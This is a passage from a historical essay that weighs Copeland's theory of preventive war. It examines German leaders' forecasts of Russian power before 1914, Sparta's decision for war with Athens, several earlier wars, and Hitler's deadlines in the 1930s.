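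Wohlforth finds that contemporaries thought Germany's relative power was at its highest between 1906 and 1909, while Copeland says German military power peaked in July 1914. Both could be right if Copeland means only that the German army and navy had never been readier. But his theory concerns power relative to rivals, and by that measure Germany had already passed its peak.

### How fast Russia was arming

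The Russian army recovered slowly from its defeat by Japan. Between 1909 and 1911 it moved much of its strength away from the western border to the Volga region, where it could respond to a threat from either direction but could not quickly help France. In spring 1912 it reversed course and planned to fight Germany and Austria at the same time. Schuker reports that this required the army to grow by 40 percent, which would take until 1917 at the earliest. It also needed railways to the west, which it had neglected for a decade. Until it had them, it would take forty days to meet its mobilization promise to France.

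Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, privately gave almost the same date as Moltke. During the July crisis he told an aide to Foreign Minister Sazonov that Russia, even with French support, would be in a position of "indisputable inferiority" to Germany and Austria until 1917 and perhaps 1918. Wohlforth quotes the remark from the aide's memoirs. Sukhomlinov had good reason to be candid, because he wanted Sazonov to know the truth but did not want to look like a coward by saying it in cabinet.

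German leaders judged the trend in Russian power well. Moltke was right that Russia was gaining on Germany, and he was wrong about the date by a year or so at most. Even a Russian war minister with full access to his own plans could not have done much better.

German leaders were less accurate about how deep their decline would be. Sukhomlinov predicted when Russia and France would stop being weaker than their opponents, but Moltke thought that by roughly the same date they would be too strong for him to handle. Equality is far short of overwhelming strength, and nothing in the Russian plans shows that Russia and France would move quickly from one to the other. The plans also had yet to be carried out. A larger Russian army would have needed many more trained men, and most peasants had about three years of primary school, which Schuker considers too little for the literacy a modern army required.

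Moltke could reply that the railways mattered more than troop numbers. The German war plan sent most of the army against France first and left the eastern border thinly held, on the assumption that Russia would be slow to mobilize. If new track had cut Russia's mobilization from forty days to thirty, Germany would have lost a quarter of the time it was counting on, even if the Russian army had not grown. This is the best argument that a modest change would have done Germany great harm, since it would have carried Russia over a threshold, though Germany had created that threshold by choosing the plan.

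### Army growth and economic growth

Armies can grow much faster than economies. Schuker says the German economy of 1914 was six times as large as that of 1850, which works out at about 2.8 percent a year. Suppose the Russian economy was growing at 3.2 percent. The ratio between the two would then shift by a tenth in about 25 years, whatever their sizes at the start. The table shows what faster Russian growth would have done, with Germany held at 2.8 percent. (The Russian rates are invented.)

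| Russian growth a year | Years for the ratio to shift by 10 percent | Years for it to shift by 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 percent | 25 | 87 |
| 4 percent | 8 | 29 |
| 5 percent | 4.5 | 16 |

The Russian army meant to grow by 40 percent in about five years. To gain that much on Germany in the same time, the Russian economy would have had to grow by about 10 percent a year. (Germany was enlarging its army too, so Russia's relative gain in soldiers would have been smaller than 40 percent.)

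The economic trend may not even have favoured Russia. Albert Ballin, the shipping magnate, and Max Warburg, a Hamburg banker, urged the Kaiser to be patient, arguing that each year of peace left Germany stronger relative to its rivals. Schuker thinks the economic statistics that Ingvar Svennilson published for the United Nations in 1954 support their view. He suggests that nobody listened because both men were Jewish and stood somewhat outside the mainstream of German public life. The capability index that Tessman and colleagues used also shows Germany's share of European power rising over the decades before the war, which is not what one would expect of a country in steep decline.

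German leaders had solid evidence that the military balance was shifting quickly toward Russia, but much weaker evidence of a shift in economic power. The military shift was also easier to undo, because it came from a Russian budget decision that Germany could answer with one of its own. Copeland expects a temporary arms lead of this kind to produce crises and harder-line policies, but usually not war.

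Copeland would probably answer that the army programme only set the deadline, and that Russia's enormous population and territory made Germany's decline permanent. With three times as many people, Russia would eventually outproduce Germany even if the average Russian remained much poorer. This may well be true, but it is a forecast about the 1930s or later, and it gives a government no reason to fight in 1914 unless it is sure it cannot keep up in the meantime.

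### Could Germany have kept up?

When Moltke said that competing with Russia was impossible, he meant in numbers of soldiers. He was right that Germany, with its smaller population, could not match Russia man for man indefinitely. But in 1914 Germany was not close to its limit. Trachtenberg cites Niall Ferguson's judgement that Germany "could and should have spent more on defense".

By a rough calculation, Germany might have matched the planned growth of the Russian army by raising military spending 40 percent, from 3.5 to 4.9 percent of national income. If the economy grew by 2.8 percent a year for three years, the same spending would come to about 4.5 percent. Extra money doesn't translate directly into more divisions, because officers take years to train. Russia could also have raised its target again. Even so, an extra one percent of national income was small compared with the obvious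 cost of a world war.

The obstacle was political. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg gave priority to a large increase in the army, but he had to overcome resistance in parliament to heavy new taxes, keep the Kaiser on his side and persuade the navy to take second place. The socialists held a third of the seats in the national parliament, while a voting system weighted by wealth kept the old elites in control of Prussia. Ferguson concludes that the German state could not make the necessary effort in peacetime, and that this helps to explain why its leaders chose war.

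Bethmann still had peaceful options when he met resistance to a tax. Copeland could say that a decline is inevitable if a government can't get the votes to stop it, since a minister has to work with the parliament he has. But Bethmann judged the political danger of a tax fight unacceptable and was prepared to risk a larger one. He said in June 1914 that a world war would greatly strengthen the socialists and might destroy some thrones. British Treasury officials had confused political and economic limits in much the same way a decade earlier.

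Germany's preparations suggest that its government had not tried everything. The historian Stig Förster, whose work Trachtenberg discusses, argues that it would have made sense for leaders who expected a long war either to mobilize the country's resources years ahead or to prevent the war. Germany's leaders did neither. They made few economic preparations and had no detailed military agreement with Austria. Moltke asked Austria only at the last minute to send its main force against Russia instead of Serbia, and Austria refused.

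Germany could also have changed its war plan. After 1912 its planners gave up every alternative to attacking France at the outset. Trachtenberg points out that in 1871 Germany had accepted France's lasting hostility in return for a border that was easier to defend. He thinks Britain would probably have stayed out of a war in which Germany invaded neither France nor Belgium, and he notes that the British prime minister told the Germans so at the last minute. If Germany had planned to stay on the defensive in the west, faster Russian mobilization would still have been unwelcome, but it would no longer have threatened Germany's whole strategy.

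Some of the growth in French and Russian military strength depended on French loans to Russia and on the longer military service that France had introduced in 1913. Left and centre-left parties won the French elections of April and May 1914, and Schuker says the swing was large enough to put the longer service in doubt. He also says that France lacked heavy artillery and had too few officers for the extra conscripts. Two months before the July crisis, German leaders therefore had new evidence that part of this growth might reverse.

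Austria-Hungary is harder to judge. Jagow believed that Germany's only reliable ally was dying and would be useless within a few years. Lichnowsky thought it was far from collapse but could never destroy South Slav nationalism by force. Austrian soldiers could be wildly confident, and Wohlforth quotes a general who stood in for Conrad as saying that Austria's chances would be "in no way unfavorable" if it fought Russia alone. The empire broke up in 1918, but only after four years of war, so its end does not show whether Jagow was right about its prospects in peace. According to Schuker, historians have recently tended to stress its virtues as a state worth preserving.

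This part of the forecast fails by both standards, at least on Russia's military growth. The options existed, and German leaders knew about most of them.

### What Russia would have done with its strength

Lichnowsky answered Jagow on 24 July. The general staff had talked idly of preventive war since Bismarck's day, he wrote, and the Russian attack it feared had never come. He argued that Russia's interests lay further east and that it had no motive for attacking Germany. In his view, Germany already had a permanent enemy in France and had no reason to make another of Russia. He noted that German trade was spreading in the Balkans anyway, at Austria's expense. He wanted Germany to keep the Austrian alliance, but not to the point of destroying itself. He also warned that nobody could keep the war local once fighting began.

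His argument from history is better than it may look. If generals had raised the same alarm for decades and nothing had happened, Jagow needed a reason to think that this time was different. Jagow's reason was that Russia would soon be stronger than before, which is evidence that it would be able to attack but not that it would want to.

Schuker considers Lichnowsky's reply unanswerable. German leaders had no intelligence of future Russian hostility and could have noticed signs of the opposite. Trade between the two countries was booming. Russia had accepted Germany's plan for a railway from Berlin to Baghdad and agreed to link its own lines to it. Almost three quarters of Russian foreign trade went out through Odessa and the Turkish Straits, so Russian leaders cared far more about the Black Sea than about Germany. In Schuker's view, Bethmann, Moltke and Jagow took it on faith that Russia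 would strike as soon as it could, a belief that rested on racial theories about Teutons and Slavs.

Jervis disagrees in his introduction to the same debate. He writes that German fears of a rearmed Russia "do not look unreasonable" to a scholar of international relations, though he allows that Germany might have found better policies.

There was more evidence for the worry than Schuker grants. In January 1914 a Russian military journal, widely thought to speak for the general staff, told its readers to get used to the idea of a "war of extermination against the Germans". Vladimir Kokovtsov, the cautious prime minister, lost his post early that year. Sazonov later recalled a "rooted conviction" in some court and military circles that the time was coming to settle accounts with Austria-Hungary. On 13 June a newspaper article headed "Russia is Ready, France Must Be Also" caused a stir in Germany.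 Trachtenberg, who collects most of this evidence, adds that Sukhomlinov, the war minister, had inspired the article. A few weeks later Sukhomlinov was warning his colleagues that Russia was not ready at all.

That article may be the clearest case of a government frightening the neighbour it hoped to deter. Sukhomlinov needed to sound tough to an audience at home. German readers could not know about his private doubts, and they had some reason to take his public words seriously.

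A few influential Russians thought their country had become less peaceful. Pyotr Durnovo, a conservative former interior minister, argued that Russia had once kept the peace by keeping its alliance with France purely defensive and staying on friendly terms with Berlin. According to Law & Liberty, he thought Russia gave up this policy when it drew closer to Britain. Durnovo's argument gives some support to both Jagow and Lichnowsky, because Russian policy had changed for the worse from a German point of view, but some people near the top of Russian politics wanted to change it back.

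Whether German leaders' fear was justified also depends on what they feared. If they feared that Russia would invade Germany in 1917 without provocation, Schuker is right that they had almost nothing to go on. But in his letter Jagow wrote mostly that Germany could not accept settled Russian dominance in the Balkans and that Russia would "stifle" Germany. This is close to Fearon's account of a state that dreads the bargains it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Russian leaders had given way twice, resented it, and fully intended to bargain harder over the Balkans and the Straits.

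In that form the fear was reasonable and probably accurate, but the danger was much smaller. Germany's ally would have lost influence in the Balkans, and Germany might have had to give up some plans in Turkey. Germany's survival was not at stake. Jagow moved from the smaller danger to the larger one within a single letter, and his only evidence for the step was the supposed mood of the Slavic race.

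German leaders also treated Russian hostility as inherent to Russia, though some of it was a reaction to Germany's actions. Relations were fairly good until 1913, when Germany sent General Otto Liman von Sanders to help rebuild the Turkish army. This alarmed Russia, which shipped nearly all its grain through the Turkish Straits. To forecast how Russia would behave in 1917, German leaders had to account for the effects of their own conduct.

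### What the war achieved

Moltke's advice assumed that a war in 1914 would go better for Germany than one in 1917, but he was far from sure that it would go well. On the night of 30 July he told his adjutant that the war would become a world war, that England would join in, and that nobody knew how it would end. According to the adjutant's unpublished account, he was in tears as he said this.

His own staff had given him good reason. Förster found that important general staff studies before the war had judged the central aim of the German plan, surrounding and destroying the French army, to be "absolutely unachievable". Schuker argues that the plan failed because the right wing needed 33 army corps to break through and the roads and railways of Belgium and northern France could carry only 22. If that is correct, Germany never had the advantage that Russia's new railways were expected to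 take away.

However, Schuker also calls the French success in stopping the Germans on the Marne a triumph of improvisation and luck, and he thinks Paris would have fallen within a month if Britain and Russia had stayed out. The German attack therefore had some chance of working. But it went through Belgium, which was the most likely way to bring Britain into the war, and Moltke expected Britain to enter.

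Victory might not have ended Germany's fears either. In *The Pity of War*, Ferguson imagines that if Britain had stood aside, a victorious Germany would have turned the continent into something like today's European Union. Maurer, in *Europe Sans War, 1914*, finds this far too optimistic. With France and Russia beaten, Germany could have built a much stronger navy, and Britain would have faced it almost alone. Maurer is concerned with British security, but his point also applies to Germany's. After fighting a great war to escape a rising Russia, Germany would have begun a rivalry with a frightened British Empire.

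Germany's defeat proves little by itself about the forecast, but three other events look like better tests.

One piece of evidence is how Russia fought. Schuker describes it as entering the war without advanced industry, working communications or modern technology, and it was out of the war by early 1918. This fits the low opinion that most German officials had of the Russian army as it stood. Russia's wartime record cannot show how the army planned for 1917 would have fought after being supplied and trained in peacetime, because the war stopped the programme. Russia's defeats are therefore not a fair test of Moltke's forecast, which was about that later army.

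German leaders who thought Russia would keep growing overlooked the chance that it might collapse, as it did in 1917. The risk was known at the time. The Kaiser himself had repeated that fear of revolution haunted Russia, and on the eve of war the Russian interior minister told a general that revolutionary ideas were dearer to the masses than a victory over Germany. Any sensible estimate of Russian power in the 1920s should have allowed for some chance of revolution, which would have made Germany's expected decline smaller. But Russia collapsed after two and a half years of enormous war, and it is only a guess that it would have done so in peacetime.

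For a few months, Russia's collapse gave Germany much of what it could have hoped to win in a preventive war. In 1918 the new Soviet government had to sign away Ukraine. Dominic Lieven argues in *The End of Tsarist Russia* (2015) that without Ukraine's people, industry and farms, Russia would no longer have been a great power, and Germany would then very probably have dominated Europe. But Germany lost control of Ukraine later that year, when it was defeated in the west. The revolution had shattered the Russian state only temporarily, and the Soviets later reconquered Ukraine.

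Finally, the Soviet victory of 1945 seems to prove Moltke right, thirty-one years after he warned Jagow. It is good evidence about potential power, since it showed that Russia's land and population could support an army able to defeat Germany.

The Soviet army's arrival in Berlin in 1945 is poor evidence for the rest of the forecast. Moltke had talked about two or three years, not 31. The Soviet Union of 1945 had a different government and economy from the tsar's Russia, it had powerful allies, and its army was in Berlin because Germany had invaded in 1941. Maurer remarks that Germany could best have avoided both Lenin and Hitler by not starting a major war in 1914. If he is right, the Soviet army reached Berlin partly because German leaders had acted on their fear of Russia.

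## Sparta and Athens, and other wars before 1815

Moltke and Jagow left letters, and people around them kept diaries, but no Spartan account survives of why Sparta went to war with Athens in 431 BC. Historians depend mostly on *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation, 1914) by Thucydides, an Athenian general who lived through the whole war.

Thucydides gave the oldest statement of the idea behind Copeland's theory. In the first book of his history, as posted by Boston Leadership Builders, he says that Athens' growing power and "the alarm which this inspired in Lacedaemon" (Sparta) made war inevitable. He considers this the real cause of the war, rather than the complaints each side made in public.

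### The two alliances

Sparta had the best army in Greece and led an alliance of cities, most of them in the Peloponnese, in southern Greece. Its full citizens trained for war and left the farming to helots, an enslaved population that far outnumbered them. The Strategy Bridge's *Revisiting Thucydides’ Explanation of the Peloponnesian War* (2016) quotes the historian Jean Ducat's view that helots and Spartans were in "a state of open war" from 520 to 460 BC. After an earthquake in 464 wrecked much of Sparta, rebel helots held out on Mount Ithome for about ten years.

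Athens had the best fleet, and after the Greeks defeated a Persian invasion in 480 and 479 BC, it took command of the cities that wanted to go on fighting Persia. Most of them came to prefer paying money over supplying ships. Athens spent the money on its own navy, which it used against any ally that tried to leave.

The two alliances fought on and off for about fifteen years until they agreed a thirty-year peace in the winter of 446/5. In 433 Athens allied with Corcyra (modern Corfu), which had a large navy and was at war with Corinth, one of Sparta's most important allies. Athens then besieged Potidaea, a city that paid it tribute but had been a Corinthian colony. It also barred the citizens of Megara, another Spartan ally, from the harbours of its empire. In 432 the cities with grievances against Athens sent speakers to Sparta to demand war.

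### The debate at Sparta

The Corinthians accused the Spartans of waiting until an enemy had doubled in size "instead of crushing it in its infancy", and hinted that they would look for another protector if Sparta did nothing. Some Athenian envoys who happened to be in Sparta warned that the outcome of a long war depends on chance, and offered to submit the quarrel to arbitration, as the peace treaty required.

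The Spartans then sent the foreigners out and debated alone. King Archidamus said Sparta was weaker than Athens at sea and had far less money. Its army could burn the farms around Athens, but the Athenians would import their food. Sparta would need a fleet to raise a revolt among Athens' allies, since most of them were islanders. He feared that the Spartans would leave the war to their children. He wanted to negotiate while Sparta found money and new allies, Greek or not, and he thought two or three years would make Sparta materially stronger.

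Sthenelaidas, one of the five magistrates called ephors, answered him briefly. He said that other people might have money and ships, but Sparta had good allies and must not betray them or let Athens grow any greater. A clear majority voted that Athens had broken the peace.

| Speaker | Effect of waiting | Expected war |
|---|---|---|
| Corinthians | Athens grows stronger | One defeat at sea would probably ruin Athens (from a later speech to the allies) |
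| Archidamus | Sparta is stronger in two or three years | Long, perhaps lasting into the next generation |
| Sthenelaidas | Allies suffer and Athens grows | No forecast |

Archidamus's view is hard to reconcile with the idea that Sparta was running out of time. He believed that two or three years of peace would improve Sparta's chances, whereas Moltke believed that the same delay would ruin Germany's. Sthenelaidas did not try to show that Archidamus was wrong. The Corinthians offered a sort of answer when the allies met to vote, proposing to borrow from the temple treasuries at Olympia and Delphi, hire away Athens' foreign rowers, and learn seamanship during the war.

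He and the majority could both have been right if Sparta stood to gain over three years, because it was starting from almost nothing at sea, and to lose over thirty. But in that case it had time to prepare first. (It was so unprepared that most of a year passed between the allies' vote and the first invasion.)

Thucydides explains Sparta's vote for war in two ways. In one passage, the Spartans feared the growth of Athens because most of Greece was already subject to it. In another, they tolerated that growth for decades and acted only when Athens began to encroach on their own alliance. The Spartans might therefore have feared Athens's future power, its existing power, or the imminent loss of their ally Corinth, and only the first fear depends on a forecast of Athenian growth.

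### Copeland's reading

Copeland treats Greece as bipolar, so in his theory Sparta could attack a near-equal. Sparta led in military power on land, while Athens had more money, more trade and more room to grow. He considers this mismatch the most dangerous. In his account, the quarrels over Corcyra, Potidaea and Megara explain only how the war started.

The Corinthians' speech to the allies supports Copeland's claim that Sparta and Athens were nearly equal, since they called Athens a match for the whole coalition. Persia's role makes it harder to treat Greece as a system of two powers, because an outside power may have been able to decide the war. Archidamus had Persia in mind, among others, when he proposed looking for non-Greek allies, and Persian money later paid for the fleet that defeated Athens.

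Copeland and Robert Gilpin, usually presented as opponents, largely agree about who acted here. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) describes Sparta as the established leader, which "gradually declined relative to its rival" and delivered an ultimatum to stop Athens from taking its place. But Gilpin thinks the two cities' policies came mainly from the kind of societies they were, Athens being a restless trading democracy and Sparta a slaveholding state opposed to any change. Copeland wants to explain the war by the shift in power alone.

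### Was Athens still growing?

Athens had obviously grown over fifty years, but Donald Kagan, a historian at Yale, argued in *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War* (1969) that this growth had stopped by the time of the peace. In his view, Athens was a satisfied power between 445 and the Corcyra affair, the peace was working, and a chain of bad decisions in Corinth, Athens and Sparta caused the war.

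| | Earlier | On the eve of war |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute a year | 460 talents when the alliance began | 600 on average |
| Coined silver in reserve | 9,700 talents at its highest | 6,000 |
| Land allies | Boeotia, Megara and Achaea in the early 440s | All three lost by 445 |
| Corcyra's fleet | About 120 ships, not allied to Athens | Perhaps 50, allied to Athens |

The silver figures come from a speech in which Thucydides has the Athenian leader Pericles reassure his fellow citizens. According to a note in Perseids' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the starting figure for tribute was 460, and 600 is an average because Athens reassessed its allies every four years. A rise from 460 to 600 over some 47 years is about 0.6 percent a year.

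Even that may be too high. From 454 the Athenians recorded on stone the sixtieth of each tribute payment that they gave to the goddess Athena. Multiplying those sums by sixty gives roughly 400 talents a year in the 430s, so the figure of 600 probably includes other income from the empire. The inscriptions, which are independent of Thucydides, don't show a sharp rise in tribute before the war.

Athens had spent the missing 3,700 talents on temples and other public buildings, and on the siege of Potidaea. A warship with 200 men at a drachma a day cost about a talent a month, so the remaining 6,000 talents alone could still keep 100 ships at sea for eight months a year for seven and a half years. Sparta had no public fund of that kind. A Spartan who compared the treasuries would have been right to worry about the gap, though it had not been widening.

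Kagan's case is strongest on land. In the 450s Athens controlled much of central Greece. It then lost a large expedition in Egypt, lost a battle in Boeotia in 447, and had to give up its posts in the Peloponnese under the peace. A Spartan comparing Athens's position on land in 435 with its position in 450 would have seen that it had weakened.

Corcyra is the best evidence against him. Its envoys told the Athenians that Greece had only three major navies, and that Athens could have two of them on its side or face two together. Corcyra's 120 ships would have increased the roughly 300 that Athens had ready by 40 percent. However, the Corinthians and their allies sank close to seventy Corcyraean ships in the battle that followed the alliance, so more than half of the fleet that Corinth had feared Athens would gain was lost before Sparta voted.

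The envoys also helped create the fear. They warned the Athenians that Sparta was jealous and wanted war, and urged them to act first by accepting the alliance. Athens accepted, and the alliance became one of the main reasons for the war the envoys had predicted.

Kagan has rebutted the claim that Athens was growing in the 430s. He has not shown that Spartans had no reason to be afraid, because Athens could start expanding again at any time, and Corcyra looked like the start of that expansion. But that fear was about what Athens would choose to do. Copeland's deep and inevitable decline requires a trend that no choice could stop, and the fourteen years of peace don't show one.

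### Ste. Croix and the helots

The Oxford historian Geoffrey de Ste. Croix reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who was to blame in *The Origins of the Peloponnesian War* (1972). He held Sparta and its allies responsible because they refused arbitration and attacked. He also played down the decree against Megara, which he thought kept Megarian citizens out of Athenian markets without stopping Megara's trade.

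He traced Spartan policy to the helots. A small citizen body living on the labour of people who hated it could not risk a long absence, a bad defeat or an enemy willing to stir up revolt. Its allies in the Peloponnese helped to contain the helots and keep out other armies. If Corinth left the alliance and took others with it, Sparta would be in danger at home. This explains the Corinthians' threat better than fear of Athenian tribute does.

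Earlier events give him some support. In about 465 Sparta secretly promised to invade Athenian territory while Athens was besieging the rebel island of Thasos, and only the earthquake stopped it. In 446 it did invade, when Megara and Euboea revolted. In 440, during a revolt on Samos, Sparta's allies debated whether to help the rebels. Before the war Sparta also promised Potidaea that it would invade Athenian territory. Athens was dealing with a rebel ally on all four occasions, and Spartan leaders seem to have spent more than thirty years looking for moments when it was busy. Fear of decline might explain this, but it would not explain why they finally fought in 431.

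### Sparta's missing citizens

Sparta was in fact declining, and for a reason that had little to do with Athens.

| Year BC | Full Spartan citizens | Ancient source |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | About 8,000 in all | Herodotus |
| 479 | 5,000 in the field at Plataea | Herodotus |
| 371 | 700 in the field at Leuctra, of whom 400 died | Xenophon |
| Fourth century | Fewer than 1,000 in all | Aristotle |

The first figure comes from a conversation Herodotus presents between an exiled Spartan king and the king of Persia, not from a census. Thebes broke Spartan power at the battle of Leuctra. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that Spartan land could have supported 30,000 infantry, but that the city had too few men to survive a single defeat.

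If Sparta had 8,000 citizens in 480 and perhaps 1,300 just before Leuctra, the number fell by about 1.7 percent a year. At a steady rate, it would have been some 3,600 in 432, less than half the number in 480. The real fall was surely uneven, because the earthquake and the wars happened during this period.

None of the speakers in 432 mentions the shortage of full Spartan citizens. Archidamus instead says that Sparta might feel confident in its superiority in heavy infantry and population, and the Corinthians also expect to have the larger numbers. They were counting the whole alliance, whose other members could make up for Spartan losses as long as they stayed loyal. Spartans may also have kept quiet on purpose, since Thucydides complains elsewhere that their secrecy made it impossible to learn the size of their army. By 425 the shortage was affecting policy. Athens captured about 120 full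 citizens on the island of Sphacteria that year, and Sparta repeatedly offered peace to get them back.

Sparta turned out to be declining, but for a reason its leaders never gave, so it would be odd to credit them with a correct forecast. Aristotle blamed the laws on land and inheritance, which let a few people accumulate estates, while citizens who could no longer pay for their share of the common meals lost their rank. Sparta could have changed those laws or made other men citizens, and it did free some helots to serve as soldiers. A long war against Athens could not reverse the decline and reduced the number of citizens faster.

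### Sparta's victory in 404

Most Greeks expected a short war. Thucydides reports in a later book that some people thought Athens could hold out for one year if Sparta invaded, some thought two, and nobody thought more than three. The Spartans also thought they could win by burning crops for a few years. The war lasted 27 years, and Archidamus' son Agis was king when Athens surrendered.

Sparta's victory came from events nobody had forecast in 432. A plague killed a large part of the Athenian population from 430 on, Athens lost a huge expedition in Sicily in 413, and Persia then gave Sparta money for a fleet. Unlike Germany in 1918, Sparta won, but not with the plan its majority had voted for. The plan it needed was closer to Archidamus' proposal to find money and foreign allies first.

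Sparta also did not keep what it had won. Athens, the rival it had feared, rebuilt its walls within fifteen years and had a new naval league by 377. Thebes, which had fought on Sparta's side, brought Sparta down 33 years after the victory over Athens. It beat Sparta at Leuctra and then freed the helots of Messenia, on whose land much of Spartan power depended.

The peaceful alternatives are hard to assess. Athens had offered arbitration, and Thucydides writes that Spartans later came to think they had been wrong to refuse it. But Pericles opposed any concession, and Sparta's last message, as Thucydides gives it, offered peace only if Athens left the other Greeks independent, which would have meant giving up its empire. Still, a king of Sparta argued in 432 that peaceful preparation would help, so his listeners knew of this option.

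### How far one historian can be trusted

Thucydides says he heard some speeches himself and got others from various people. He made his speakers say what he thought each occasion called for, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what was said. The Spartans debated in private, but he may have learned years later what they said, since Athens exiled him in 424 BC and he then spent time among Sparta's allies.

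This is a particular problem for using Archidamus's speech as evidence, because his predictions are almost too accurate. He foresees that ravaging farms won't work, that money will decide the war, that Sparta will need foreign help, and that the next generation will inherit the fighting. The king may have been that wise, but Thucydides lived to see Athens lose. If Thucydides wrote the speech after the events it describes, it can't count as a forecast that they confirmed.

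The fear of Athens is also Thucydides' own explanation of the war. He says that people didn't speak openly about the real cause, so he can't simply be reporting what they said. He knew the men and the period, and it would be unreasonable to think he invented the fear. His word is decent evidence that many voters felt it. But he doesn't record any Spartan estimate of how fast Athens was growing or how powerful it would become, and without one nobody can say whether the Spartans judged the depth of their decline correctly. Evidence such as the tribute inscriptions can be used to check the facts about Athenian power, but it doesn't show what the voters believed.

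### Copeland's other early wars

Copeland has six more cases before 1815. Records of what leaders thought improve over time, though not always in his favour.

| War | Declining attacker, in Copeland's account | Surviving record of leaders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Carthage and Rome, 218 BC | Carthage | None from Carthage |
| France and the Habsburgs, 1521 | France | Royal letters, ambassadors' reports |
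| Thirty Years' War, 1618 | Spain | Detailed council papers |
| Wars of Louis XIV, from 1688 | France | Ministers' and generals' letters |
| Seven Years' War, 1756 | Prussia | The king's letters and political writings |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1803 | France | Napoleon's letters and orders |

The main source for Carthage is Polybius, a Greek who wrote about two generations later and had powerful Roman friends. Rome had the greater potential power. Polybius lists more than 700,000 men whom Rome and its allies could call on in 225 BC, while Hannibal reached Italy with about 26,000. But Polybius attributes the war to the anger of Hannibal's father over an earlier defeat, Rome's seizure of Sardinia, and Carthage's confidence after its success in Spain, the last of which is a motive for a rising power.

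In 1521 France faced Charles V, who by the age of nineteen had inherited Spain, the Netherlands, Naples and the Austrian lands and been elected emperor. Francis I could see without any forecast that Habsburg territory now lay on most sides of France. The great jump in Charles's power had already happened, so Francis mainly feared how Charles would use it.

Spain has by far the best record. Its ministers and writers spoke openly of *declinación*, and in 1619 the Council of Castile sent the king a report on the emptying of the Castilian countryside. That same year Baltasar de Zúñiga, the minister who did most to bring Spain into the war in Germany, wrote that Spain could not reconquer the rebel Dutch by force. Spain went back to war with them anyway when a twelve-year truce ran out in 1621, because many ministers thought the truce was costing it more in overseas trade than fighting would. They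 were right about the trend, but the war lasted until 1648, drained Castile further, and ended with Spain recognizing Dutch independence.

Louis XIV attacked in the Rhineland in September 1688, the month in which the Habsburg emperor's army took Belgrade from the Turks. Louis feared that the emperor would turn west after finishing in the east, and Austria did come out of its Turkish war a much greater power. But Louis and his ministers badly misjudged the war they were starting, which they expected to take a few months and which took nine years. With the French army busy on the Rhine, William of Orange was free to sail to England and take the throne, and he brought England into the coalition against France.

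A clerk in the Saxon archives was selling Frederick the Great of Prussia copies of diplomatic papers, and in 1756 Frederick learned from them that Austria and Russia meant to attack him the following year. Historians have since confirmed the plan from the archives. Frederick was therefore largely right about his rivals' intentions, the judgement for which the Germans of 1914 had the least evidence. But he had discovered a planned attack rather than a decline in Prussia's power. His invasion of Saxony helped bring France into the war against him.

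Britain declared war on France in 1803, which makes it hard to treat France as the declining attacker. That January, when Napoleon wrote instructions for the general he was sending to India, he assumed that war would not begin before the autumn of 1804, and he wanted the time to rebuild his navy. On this evidence, Britain had more reason than France to go to war soon.

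## Germany in 1939-41 and Japan in 1941

German and Japanese leaders before the Second World War left much better records than the Spartans or Carthaginians. They wrote down how strong they expected their rivals to become and by what year, and historians have since established most of the actual figures.

Copeland explains Germany's war much as he explains the war of 1914. In his account, Germany had the best army in Europe but far less land and far fewer people than the Soviet Union, and German leaders feared Soviet growth. He adds that many generals who cared little for Hitler's racial theories shared this fear.

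Other historians explain the war mainly by Hitler's aims. Richard Evans, in *Autarky*, argues that Hitler intended a war for "living space" in eastern Europe from the beginning. As evidence he cites *Mein Kampf*, Hitler's book of the 1920s, and a speech to army and party officers in February 1934. Hitler told them that within eight years Germany would have to create living space in the east for its surplus population. He said the western powers would not allow this, so Germany might have to strike short blows against them first. Britain and France had barely begun to rearm in early 1934, so fear of their rearmament can't explain why he chose a date around 1942.

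### Hitler's deadlines

In August 1936 Hitler wrote a secret memorandum that became the basis of Germany's Four-Year Plan (*Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky*, 1936). Its opening pages are good evidence for Copeland's theory. Hitler asked his readers to compare the Red Army with what soldiers had expected of it ten or fifteen years earlier, and then imagine another ten, fifteen or twenty years of such growth. He predicted that a Soviet victory would annihilate the German people.

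The rest of the memorandum fits Evans better. Hitler argued that Germany was overpopulated, its farms could not produce substantially more, and its exports were unlikely to grow. His "final solution" to these shortages was to extend Germany's living space. Horiuchi (2012) reports in *The Important Decisions under the Hitler Administration in 1936* that the plan required an army ready for action and an economy fit for war within four years.

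On 5 November 1937, Hitler told his foreign minister and military chiefs when he expected Germany's advantage to end. His adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach (1937), in *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*, recorded him as saying that Germany's position could only get worse after 1943–45. Its weapons would be going out of date, other countries would have rearmed, and the Nazi leaders would be older. Hitler named Britain and France as the "hate-inspired antagonists" Germany had to reckon with, but thought Soviet intervention "more than doubtful" because of Japan.

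This is a problem for Copeland, because if Soviet growth had been the main reason for war, Hitler would probably have said so when he explained the timing to his commanders. Copeland can reply that beating the western powers was a step towards beating the Soviet Union, but historians who stress ideology say the same.

| When Hitler spoke or wrote | When he thought Germany should be ready or would lose its advantage |
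|---|---|
| February 1934 | Living space needed within eight years, by 1942 |
| August 1936 | Army and economy ready within four years, by 1940 |
| November 1937 | Decline after 1943–45 |
| August 1939 | Conditions less favourable in two or three years, 1941 or 1942 |
| November 1939 | Advantage over Britain and France perhaps gone in six months |
| Late 1940 | Germany at its peak, and the Soviet army at its weakest, in spring 1941 |

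The last three rows come from speeches that Van Evera quotes. The dates do not follow any single estimate of a rival's growth. Hitler was also trying to persuade his listeners each time. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, point out that the commanders had asked for the 1937 meeting because a steel shortage was delaying rearmament. In August 1939 Hitler was addressing generals who, in Van Evera's judgement, might otherwise have plotted to stop the war, as some had in 1938.

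### Was Germany running out of time?

Hitler was right that Germany would lose its lead over Britain and France, so he had reason not to wait if war was coming anyway. Britain and France together spent about twice as much on arms as Germany in 1933. By Van Evera's figures, Germany passed them in 1935 and spent twice as much as they did in 1937 and 1938. But they had about one and a half times Germany's manufacturing output, and by 1939 they were closing the gap. Britain built about 2,800 aircraft in 1938 and 15,000 in 1940, while German output rose from about 5,200 to a little over 10,000. Adam Tooze, an economic historian, argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that by 1939 Germany lacked the steel and foreign currency to rearm much faster.

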